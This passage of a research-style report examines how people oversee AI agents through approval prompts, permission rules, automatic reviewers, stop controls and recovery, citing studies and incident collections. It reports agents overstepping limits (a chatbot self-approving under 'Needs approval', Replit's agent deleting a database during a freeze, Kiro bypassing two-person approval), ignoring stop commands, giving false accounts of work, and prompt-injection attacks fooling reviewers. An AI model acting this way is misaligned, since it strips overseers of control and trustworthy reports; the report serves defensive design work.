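If the harmful action is equally likely to come at any point in the 500, then according to the formula, a reviewer who is asked about every action catches it only 27% of the time, because most requests arrive when the reviewer is exhausted. With the filter, the reviewer gets about 51 requests and catches 86% of the harmful actions among them. Since the filter misses 5% of harmful actions, the reviewer catches 82% overall, about three times the rate without the filter.

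Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult. The safest policy sent 64 to 72% of them to the reviewer, depending on $C$. When $C$ was 25, the share of dangerous actions that got through was 42% under the best policy and 57% when the reviewer saw every action.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one harmful request among routine ones. When the system asked people to approve 88% of routine actions, 50 extra actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked them to approve 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 extra actions.

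This is a simulation with no human participants. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, so the finding that too many prompts reduce safety follows from the assumption. Real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh, and may recover after a break. A designer can still use the model to see what to measure, which is how quickly real users of the product stop noticing harmful requests.

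### When to ask during a long task

A prompt can also come too late. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use agents that worked through a task and asked for confirmation only at the end. Seven disliked confirming only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually had to search the agent's steps from the beginning, explain the mistake and wait for the agent to redo the rest. But one of them would rather have done the task themselves than check every step.

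The risk in waiting grows quickly. If step $m$ succeeds with probability $p_m$ and the user last checked after step $i$, the chance that everything is still right at step $j$ is

$$p_{i+1} \times p_{i+2} \times \dots \times p_j$$

If each step is 95% reliable, the chance that every step is correct is 60% after ten steps and 21% after thirty. Zhou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that estimates the time people spend on checking, finding errors and waiting for corrections, then places checks to minimise the expected total. It spaces checks further apart when the agent is reliable and closer together when mistakes take longer to find or correct.

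In a test with 48 people on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, checks scheduled by the algorithm reduced the average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The agent was simulated, with a fixed error rate. The study also didn't compare the algorithm with a simple rule, such as checking every five steps, which might give most of the benefit.

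The algorithm minimises time on the assumption that the agent can redo a step. This works when the email assistant sorts a year of receipts, because the user could check the first few before it continues. It doesn't work for a payment or a message to a stranger, so the prompt has to come immediately before those actions, however much time a later check would save. As in SecureClaw, an approval should no longer count if the amount or recipient changes.

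### Keeping prompts for rare, serious and irreversible actions

An approval prompt is most valuable when the right answer depends on something only the user knows and a mistake would be serious and permanent. The case for using few prompts is that other controls suit other actions better. If the user can reverse an action, they can review the result afterwards, when it is easier to judge. If nobody should ever approve an action, such as forwarding password-reset links to a stranger, a fixed limit is safer than a prompt.

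Zhong and colleagues built a file system for agents that asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file and holds all changes for one review at the end. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user than the usual prompts did, and the agents succeeded just as often (99%). The final review still takes attention, and a user in a hurry could accept a long list of changes as carelessly as a series of prompts.

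It is difficult to decide which actions are serious enough to need approval. If the assistant asks only about large payments, a thief could request several small ones, so the designer should count the day's total as well as each amount. Judgements of what is serious also vary. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers, and it labelled 87 safe in the most relaxed role but only 45 in the most cautious. Human users probably differ too, so they should be able to add approval prompts of their own.

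The evidence that people would keep reading rare prompts is indirect. Felt and colleagues did not test their procedure on users, and Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short for habits to form. The browser study at least shows that most people heed some warnings in ordinary use, and the warnings they heeded most were the most reliable.

The email assistant could sensibly start by asking for approval before the first payment to a new account and before sending a sensitive document to a new recipient. Most private users would see a few prompts a month. A company that pays a hundred new suppliers a day could not use the same rule, because its accounts staff would soon approve payments as automatically as Android users accepted permissions.

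## Replacing repeated approvals with standing rules or automatic review

Accounts staff who pay a hundred new suppliers a day need a way to settle most requests without a prompt. They can use a standing rule, which permits a whole class of actions in advance. Staff can write the rule themselves, or software can predict it from what they allowed before. They can also use an automatic reviewer, a model that decides whether another AI system's action may proceed or must go to a person.

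### Specifying, deriving and enforcing a permission

A written rule does nothing unless something enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Her rule was only a sentence in the model's input, and the agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

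Michael and Roesner break the path from a user's wish to a blocked action into three stages. They applied this scheme to 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for permissions that individual users can influence. Some proposals use more than one method at a stage, so the table gives only the commonest methods:

| Stage | What happens | Commonest methods (number of proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | The user expresses a permission | Plain language (6); a fixed choice such as always, once or never (5); no direct input (5) |
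| Derive | The system turns this into an internal rule | Uses the user's choice exactly (9); a model predicts the rule from the request or context (7); a model translates the user's words (4) |
| Enforce | Something checks each action against the rule | Ordinary software (12); a second model (3); the user, case by case (3) |

Suppose the email assistant's user writes, "Never send my medical letters to anyone except my doctor." A model might translate this into a rule that blocks any email with a medical attachment unless it goes to the doctor's address. The rule could miss letters pasted into the body of an email, and software that enforces it exactly would let them through. If a second model enforces the rule instead, it might recognise the pasted letter, but a stranger's email might also cause it to let the letter through.

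Michael and Roesner found that the proposals mostly pursue three aims. Twelve try to reduce the user's effort, eleven express the rules formally so that software can check them, and twelve enforce the rules predictably, without depending on a model's judgement. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieves all three aims.

The two they name as closest are PRUDENTIA, which still depends on a person to approve exceptions, and the system in *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026). In the second system, the user can type a request, such as access to the calendar for July, and a model turns it into a permission for the user to check and edit. If the permission later proves too narrow, the system displays what is missing. However, Sharma and Grossman do not formally define the rules, and enforcement relies partly on code that each tool's developers write and that might itself use a model.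 Permissions can also overlap, so a user who removes one may leave the access in place under another.

Michael and Roesner's conclusion that nobody combines all three aims may be slightly too strong, because their own lists for each aim include a proposal called FORGE. In FORGE, users write in plain language, the rules are formal, and ordinary software enforces them. Michael and Roesner may discount it because a model translates the plain language into formal rules. Either way, nobody has proved that the enforcement code is correct in any of the 21 systems.

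Being unable to change or withdraw a permission later is a less technical problem, but it may matter more to users. Only six of the proposals clearly allow such changes, and two of those six allow them only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's decisions but offer no way to prevent or undo that learning. Someone who lets the assistant share an address with one courier might then be unable to stop it from sharing the address with the next.

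### Permissions in five commercial agents

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents by giving them access to a dummy mailbox or folder and changing the settings.

| Agent | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself |
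| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, on request | An old session kept its access when reopened, and the app had no control for withdrawing it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval in advance | It asked before every action that needed permission |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, or an automatic reviewer | The reviewer was off by default and, once on, covered every tool in the session |

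The result for the Claude chatbot is the most worrying. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the action as requiring no approval. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but a user who has selected "Needs approval" has good reason to expect the chatbot to ask before taking any action.

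The finding on ChatGPT's agent mode is hard to reconcile with the AI Agent Index, which recorded at the end of 2025 that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at sensitive steps such as a checkout. The product may have changed, or it may ask at a checkout but not when it opens a mailbox.

Both companies have since superseded the models tested, and the settings may also have changed. Yan consulted the documentation for two coding agents in August. By then, Claude Code had an automatic reviewer and offered "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for tools, commands, folders and websites, which its software enforced. Codex combined approval modes with fixed rules and a sandbox. Programmers could therefore already use enforced standing rules if they were willing to write them in terms of commands and folders. This does not show whether Anthropic has corrected the chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, so anyone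 relying on it would need to repeat the draft test to find out.

### An experiment with rules that users write

Most people who want an email assistant don't think in commands and folders, so Yan tested rules about consequences instead. The user chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

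Yan recruited US adults who did not work in the software industry and analysed results from 113 of them. All participants first said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples from each category. They then supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of morning email and calendar tasks, a trip to the airport and evening follow-up. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip's budget.

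One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which let eight actions through and sent ten to the participant. The third group set a rule for each of the four categories before the day began. In that group, five of the 11 necessary actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | User rules |
|---|---|---|---|
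| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the action and the order of events, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so approval of each action and automatic review did not block more overreach simply by refusing everything.

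The rules mostly failed because they usually left the decision to a later prompt. The 35 participants set 140 rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the group's 245 overreach actions, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

This group's high approval rate is harder to explain. It was the highest of the three groups for all seven overreach actions. Part of the gap arises because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the prompts went to less cautious people. But this can't explain the whole result, because the 39.6% already includes everything that the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that anything still reaching them was acceptable. Yan did not ask for their reasons, so this is only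 a guess.

Participants had some reason to choose "ask". Three of the categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" would have blocked useful work, as it did 11 times. Salerno and colleagues likewise found that software practitioners accept or reject the same permission depending on its scope, the task and the environment. However, both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

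Participants' stated preferences also predicted their later behaviour poorly. They approved 24 of 56 prompts about overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups did.

#### How far the result can be trusted

Yan assigned the first participants at random, but after exclusions only 16 of them were in the group that used the rules. Yan then recruited more people into that group alone, and these later recruits could have differed from the randomly assigned participants. Without them, the rules group was slightly further behind, by 25.0 points compared with approval of each action and 19.0 compared with automatic review. The later recruits therefore did not cause the result, although the fully randomised comparison includes only 16 people who used the rules.

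A more serious limitation is that some of the overreach may have been harmless. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's goals did not require it. In the rules group, 31 participants received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight. All of them approved it, and many people would be glad of such a call. Buying $12 of travel insurance is a matter of taste. The experiment therefore shows that user rules let more unrequested actions through, but not that they caused more harm. No attacker took part, nobody's money was at risk, and the average session lasted about 11 minutes.

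The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the problem comes from writing rules or from these four broad categories. The time savings might also grow with longer use, since people set the rules only once.

A real product would have to decide which category each tool belongs to. Yan built a program that uses a model to do this from each tool's name and description, and tested it on 120 tools that three people had labelled. When Yan simulated a "never" rule, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. Five of ten tools chosen as difficult got different labels when the model classified them repeatedly. Yan concludes that such a program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

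### Making the rules narrower

Yan suggests that the system help users replace "ask" with a more specific rule. If someone keeps approving messages to one colleague, the system could offer a rule that allows those messages but still requires approval for messages to anyone else. It could also show in advance which actions will prompt the user for approval.

When a user clicks "Always allow", many products permit every later use of that tool. Conleash, presented in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), permits only uses within a stated boundary, such as a particular area on a map. In a study with 16 people, 13 said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. A narrow default therefore helps most when users aren't paying attention.

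The boundaries of an agent's permissions also need to narrow. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that most of the products they examined let permissions accumulate during a session, and only two, Cursor and OpenClaw, supported reducing them. The email assistant's permission to pay the energy company, for example, could end after a year or as soon as the account number changes.

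### Predicting what a user would decide

A system that predicts users' permission decisions could save them from writing rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share in a range of situations. For each item, such as a passport number or a film preference, participants could always share it, share it once, refuse once, or never share it.

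On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of items and "never" for 10.7%. More than half of their answers were therefore requests to be asked again next time, much like the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment. Participants chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment items but only 22.2% of finance items.

Wu and colleagues' predictor combines a language model with collaborative filtering, the technique that film services use to recommend what similar viewers liked. The language model receives suggestions from collaborative filtering, along with the user's past decisions and some facts about the user, such as their age range and attitude to privacy.

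The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. In 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused to share data, it wrongly predicted that they would share it. This is the more dangerous kind of error because it leaks data. Restricting the predictor to confident predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but it then covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide on the rest.

The predictor was 66.9% accurate for new users, who had no past decisions for it to use. This was less accurate than always answering "share", which would have been right 69.3% of the time because participants had agreed to share the data in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. However, always sharing would also have exposed all the data that participants wanted to protect. When the predictor could use a person's decisions from one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

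The predictor's accuracy also varied between users. It was right every time for 12.7% of them, but only 49.0% of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. A designer could switch prediction off for users like this once there are enough decisions to identify them.

The test was easier than real use in that it included only firm "always" and "never" answers and left out the cases in which people wanted to be asked again. Those cases are probably the hardest to predict, and a predictor that decided them would override the user's request to be asked.

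A predictor trained on people's decisions will also reproduce their mistakes. When participants in the study wrongly believed that the assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared the data about 78% of the time. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), a study of smartphone permissions, instead tries using a short statement of the user's preferences. It warns that a poorly worded statement may lead to wrong decisions, and that people often act differently from what they say they want.

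Attackers might also try to corrupt the predictor. Wu and colleagues assume that it is trustworthy and that the agent's model cannot reach it. A commentator in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* advises organisations to treat the predictor as protected infrastructure. For the email assistant, that would mean storing the record of past decisions where no email or added tool could alter it.

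### Comparing designs with simulated users

Wu and colleagues tested a predictor on its own, whereas Janus, a system for building and automatically comparing permission designs, can test a whole agent. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) used the system to evaluate six designs that give the user different roles. They ran the designs in three scenarios with three simulated responders, which are programs that stand in for people answering prompts.

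In tests with simulated users, user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design was best in every context. The results also depended on whether the simulated users behaved realistically, for instance by tiring of prompts.

One of their examples suggests why the user's input matters. An email asks the assistant to forward the details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative or a stranger. A broad rule could go wrong here, because allowing one cousin to have the address should not allow everyone who claims to be a cousin to have it. One of the six designs can turn a single decision into a wider rule, and Yan notes that, in the simulations, a rule suited to one case did not always fit a later one.

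Simulations let designers compare many designs under identical conditions without recruiting the many human participants this would otherwise need. But a simulated responder behaves as its programmer expects people to behave. A programmer would probably not have included the increase in approvals that Yan observed among people who had written rules. A designer could use Janus to eliminate weak designs, then test the remaining ones on people.

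### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer needs no rules or history from the user. Yan's experiment used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer. For each action, it received the user's task, what had just happened and a neutral description of the request, then either allowed the action or sent it to the user. It sent the user all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 necessary ones.

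The reviewer therefore made no dangerous mistakes in this small test. Overreaching actions went ahead only because participants approved them, which they did 46.1% of the time. A stricter reviewer could have blocked the seven actions itself, but it would also have blocked the three necessary ones and the airport call that most people wanted.

Automatic reviewers do less well when the situation is ambiguous or someone is trying to fool them. Yan cites AmPermBench, a test of automatic permission systems, in which reviewers missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's Auto Mode shows the risk more directly, because it presented every step as a sensible part of an innocent task.

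A reviewer adds most protection when it fails for different reasons from the agent. The probability that an attack gets past both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{agent fooled}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses it} \mid \text{agent fooled})$$

Suppose an attack fools the agent 1% of the time. If the reviewer misses 10% of those cases, the attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts. But if the text that fools the agent nearly always fools the reviewer too, the success rate stays close to 1% and the reviewer adds almost no protection.

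One way to keep the failures separate is to withhold the stranger's text from the reviewer and have ordinary software describe the action. However, a reviewer that can't see the plumber's invoice can't detect anything odd about it. Either way, the agent should not review its own actions. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and sometimes encounter on-screen permission requests. Changing the task but not the request substantially changed the agents' answers, although the effect varied by model. Better instructions helped in some settings but not consistently.

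Users also need to know when a reviewer is making decisions for them. Michael and Roesner argue that every agent should disclose this. An email assistant could let its user switch on the reviewer for calendar changes but not payments, and could keep a list of what the reviewer has approved.

### Is agent security a problem of human interaction?

Wang and colleagues argue that people must keep the final say, and that agent security is therefore fundamentally a problem of how people and agents interact. They examined 59 academic papers and 21 commercial or open-source agent systems as of April 2026, and counted how many used each of five approaches:

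| Approach | Academic papers | Systems, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope: which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approving actions as they arise | 5 | 15 |
| Writing rules | 13 | 14 |
| Labelling data by how far to trust it | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring: checking actions against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues begin their argument with the user's request, which is often vague. "Fix this bug", for example, doesn't specify which files the agent may delete. Some of the missing information, such as how much risk the user will accept, is only in the user's head, so no model, however capable, can recover it from the text. When one model checks another, the same kind of attack may also fool both. A person who writes a rule or approves an action expresses their wishes directly, so no model has to infer them. Wang and colleagues also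 cite the adoption figures as evidence that companies have learned this from experience.

The point about missing information is the most persuasive. Even the best automatic reviewer can't know whether the plumber came on Tuesday unless its input includes a record of the visit. But this only justifies asking people about some actions. Wang and colleagues accept this, and want models to filter out the clear cases and draft rules for people to edit.

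The argument from adoption is weaker, since companies may choose prompts because they are easy to build or because a user who clicked "allow" seems to share the blame. Wang and colleagues call the present forms of human participation broken. They write that users click through more than 90% of browsers' SSL warnings, but field records from Chrome and Firefox showed lower rates.

Some of Wang and colleagues' claims about products do not fit the automatic reviewers now on sale. They write that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe, but according to Michael and Roesner, a model decides whether to approve every action in Claude Code's Auto Mode. Researchers posted a stress test of that mode in April 2026, the month of Wang and colleagues' cut-off, but Wang and colleagues' account of Claude Code does not mention it. They also count no products that use intent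 anchoring, although the Claude chatbot that inferred permission from a user's request was doing something very similar.

The claim that products never leave an individual decision to a model does not hold for Auto Mode. The narrower claim that people set the outer limits does hold, because a person still switches Auto Mode on and can restrict what the agent may access.

Wang and colleagues answer three objections to their position. The first is that models are improving so quickly that full automation will soon be possible. They reply that better models will still lack the user's private context and that using one model to guard another will still be circular. Their point about context is stronger than their point about circularity, because a designer can reduce the failures the two models share by giving the reviewing model different information.

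One objection to requiring human approval is that people cannot keep up with the number of actions agents take. One proposed answer is to make participation less tiring, as browser designers did with clearer and rarer warnings. A research system called RTBAS asks only about risky actions, and it stopped every targeted attack in its tests while losing 2% of its usefulness. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code's actions run without approval inside a sandbox reduced its permission prompts by 84%. Both methods work by removing people from most decisions, so the objection seems largely right about individual actions.

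The last objection is that the subject belongs to human-computer interaction, not security. Wang and colleagues reply that interface researchers may not know how attackers behave, while security researchers often assume that users read every warning. Yan's experiment supports them, because an engineer who checked only whether the "ask" rules produced prompts would have found no problem.

### Combining the methods

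The email assistant can use several of these methods in a fixed order, so that a weaker check never overrides a stronger one:

1. Software applies the fixed limits first. Nothing can release a password-reset message to a stranger, including the user's own rules.
2. It then looks for a standing rule that covers the exact case, such as paying the energy company's usual account up to £200. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies, as in Yan's program.
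3. If no rule applies and the user could easily undo the action, an automatic reviewer may allow it.
4. Everything else goes to the user, including any case in which the reviewer is unsure or fails to answer.

Predictions about what a user will approve are best offered as suggestions. After the user has approved three similar payments, the assistant could propose a rule and show which past payments it would have covered. The user can then narrow the rule or decline it.

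The company with a hundred new suppliers a day could let the software pay any invoice up to a set amount if the account number matches one that staff have confirmed by telephone. Staff would still have to make a hundred calls a day, but a call can reveal a false account number, which clicking "allow" cannot do.

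## Helping people notice, stop and undo harm

Fixed limits, approvals and telephone calls will not stop every attack or mistake. When one gets through, people need a readable record of what the system did, a stop control that works outside the model, and ways to withdraw the system's access and reverse its effects. The designer has to provide these in advance because, for example, data cannot be backed up after the system has deleted it.

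### A compromise of the email assistant

Suppose the filter that keeps password-reset messages away from the assistant fails to recognise one from an online shop. At 2:10 a.m., a stranger's email causes the assistant to forward that message to an outside address, then delete both the email and the sent copy. The assistant also saves a false note about the landlord's bank account and schedules a payment for 9 a.m. Recovery might go like this:

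1. Ordinary software sends an alert to the user's phone, saying that the assistant has written to an unfamiliar address. The alert does not go by email, because the assistant could delete it.
2. At 7:30 the user wakes up, sees the alert and presses a stop button. The software that carries out the model's requests now refuses all of them and cancels the scheduled payment.
3. The user withdraws the assistant's access in the settings of the mailbox, calendar, messaging service and bank. Stopping the assistant would not be enough if the attacker had copied its credentials.
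4. The user opens the record of the night's actions, which shows what the assistant sent, deleted, saved and scheduled, and which email came before each action.
5. The user checks that nobody else has got into the mailbox, since whoever controls it can reset the other passwords. The user then changes the shop password, signs out all other devices, and looks for strange orders or a changed recovery address.
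6. The user restores the deleted messages and removes the false note, along with anything else the assistant saved after reading the stranger's email.
7. Once the developer has fixed the filter, the user reconnects the services one at a time, leaving the bank until last.

The attacker had more than five hours to use the link while the user was asleep. When a warning sign is this serious, the software should pause the assistant automatically, even if that means some false alarms, and let the user decide in the morning whether to restart it.

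### Stop controls and revocable access

The stop button has to work outside the model because a typed "stop" is only more text for the model to process. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study of incidents involving AI agents, describes a researcher whose agent kept deleting her emails despite her commands to stop. She had to get to her computer and end the program there, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

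A stop control also has to cover actions that are waiting to run. In another case from the study, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and added instructions to its queue. Nobody noticed the instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone.

Access is easier to withdraw if each service gives the assistant its own credential, which the user can cancel without changing their own password. But withdrawing access does not remove what the system has already copied. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues. An email assistant should therefore offer to delete its stored copies and notes when the user disconnects the mailbox, but keep the record of its actions, which the user still needs.

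### A record of effects

People often notice damage quickly. Zhong and colleagues examined the consequences in 207 of their 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the report made clear whether users noticed the harm, they noticed it at once in 83% of cases, noticed it later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%. The unnoticed cases mostly involved silent theft of credentials, which security researchers reported. Since people seldom report harm they haven't noticed, the true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher.

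The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a record of its actions. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. The record should therefore come from the software that performs the actions, as should the information in approval prompts.

The record also needs to show actions that leave no visible trace, such as reading a secret file. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners understand agents mainly through outputs, changed files, logs and other things they can observe, and are less sure how agents use data. For the email assistant, the record should list which sensitive messages it opened as well as what it did with them.

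Few people would read a complete list of every step an agent took. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, instead shows which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed over the whole session. It shows net changes, so the user doesn't have to think about a temporary file that the agent created and then removed. A summary like this would be dangerous for email, because sending a message and deleting the sent copy leaves the mailbox looking the same. The email assistant's record could show net changes for things that stay in the account, but it must list separately everything that left it.

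### Undoing what the system did

Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, the user did so easily in 31% and with substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, the user lost some or all of the data for good.

The YoloFS file system improves the chances of stopping harm because it holds the agent's changes for the user's final review, and the agent cannot accept them itself. It also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and go back if something looks wrong. Agents detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agent left them alone, but the user could still reject them.

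An email assistant cannot hold everything back in this way, because some of its actions affect other people. The designer has to consider each kind of effect:

| Effect | What makes it reversible | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted email | A holding folder that the assistant cannot empty | Nothing, if the user looks before the folder clears |
| Moved appointment | A saved copy of the earlier calendar | Guests who have already changed their plans |
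| Sent message | A few minutes' delay before it leaves | After the delay, the user can only send a correction |
| Payment | A delay, or help from the bank | Money that the bank cannot recover |
| Leaked reset link | Nothing, though the user can cancel the link or change the password | Whatever the attacker read or did in the meantime |

### The Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied how failures between people and agents change when agents act with more autonomy. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as of 17 June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, of which 950 remained after they removed duplicates.

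Next they checked each record against its news reports and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not concern an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents. To see what the search had missed, they screened 280 of the remaining 2,775 records and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents in total. All 23 fitted the study's existing categories, so the missed incidents affect its counts more than its list of failures.

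The researchers took three stages from Amershi and colleagues' guidelines: during interaction, when wrong, and over time. To develop the failure modes, they described what went wrong in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They also coded each incident as low autonomy if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, or high autonomy if the agent led the work. Two researchers coded 139 incidents independently and agreed closely, especially on autonomy.

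The table gives the number of incidents for each failure mode. One incident can count under several modes.

| Stage | What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or what role it had | 63 | 25 |
| | They couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | They couldn't see what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 19 | 19 |
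| | They couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | The agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| | The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 6 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a human failed | 25 | 17 |
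| | People couldn't undo the action or get a remedy | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifted from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 |
| | People came to depend on the agent in unhealthy ways | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, "no effective repair" usually meant that a chatbot kept repeating a false claim about someone, while at high autonomy it meant that the agent had done something nobody could undo. One agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

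Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied collections of failures, which leave out the far more numerous occasions when nothing went wrong, so their evidence cannot show whether failures are rarer at low autonomy. It therefore does not fully support their conclusion that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form a failure takes but not whether the deployment produces one. They also warn that their method partly explains why they found no new failure modes at high autonomy, since they derived the categories from the same 695 incidents, 453 of which were at low autonomy.

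Lack of time to intervene appears in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), compared with six of the 453 low-autonomy incidents (1%). The researchers draw no conclusion from such differences because the collections are not a representative sample. Still, the large difference suggests that high autonomy makes it harder to intervene in time, since an agent can finish a series of actions before anyone looks.

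Public records also probably contain too many severe cases, consumer products and English-language news stories, and too few failures that companies dealt with privately. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are from the later years, so some differences may be due to changes in products or in what journalists covered. Neither collection records how autonomous the agent was, whether anyone had to approve the action, or whether the action could be undone, so the researchers had to infer these from the news reports. The researchers also defined agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants.

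Many of the incidents involved no attacker, only an agent that misread an ordinary request. For example, a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs disappeared while Anthropic's Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop. Such cases provide little evidence of how often attacks succeed, but they are useful for designing recovery, because the owner of the photographs needs the same backup whether an attacker or a misunderstanding caused the loss.

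### What people could see, stop and reverse at Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes during a freeze. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the agent deleted the live database anyway, and the founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. Removing the agent's permission to write to the database would have enforced the freeze, which was only a verbal instruction.

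People can reverse such a deletion only if a copy exists that the agent cannot reach. In a later case, a coding agent working for the company PocketOS used a credential that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. It deleted the database and all the backups on the same storage in about nine seconds. A backup protected by a separate credential would have helped the company recover its data, while a stop button would hardly have helped in so short a time.

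The December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected people further from the agent. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a bug. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that it inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Customers could see that the service was down, but they had no connection to the agent, could not stop it, and depended entirely on Amazon to restore the service.

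The case also shows a weakness in approval rules. The two-person rule rested on the assumption that anyone with the engineer's access was a person exercising judgement. If an agent has its own identity, software can apply the rule to the agent, however senior the engineer who started it is.

### Drone operators, pilots and drivers under simulated attack

Noticing an attack on a physical system often depends on comparing two independent sources of information. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals so that a vehicle miscalculates its position. This changes where a drone appears on the operator's map, but not what its camera shows. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) tested whether operators could detect spoofing by comparing the map with the camera feed, and concluded that the method is viable. The operators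 used two main strategies, which did not differ significantly in accuracy.

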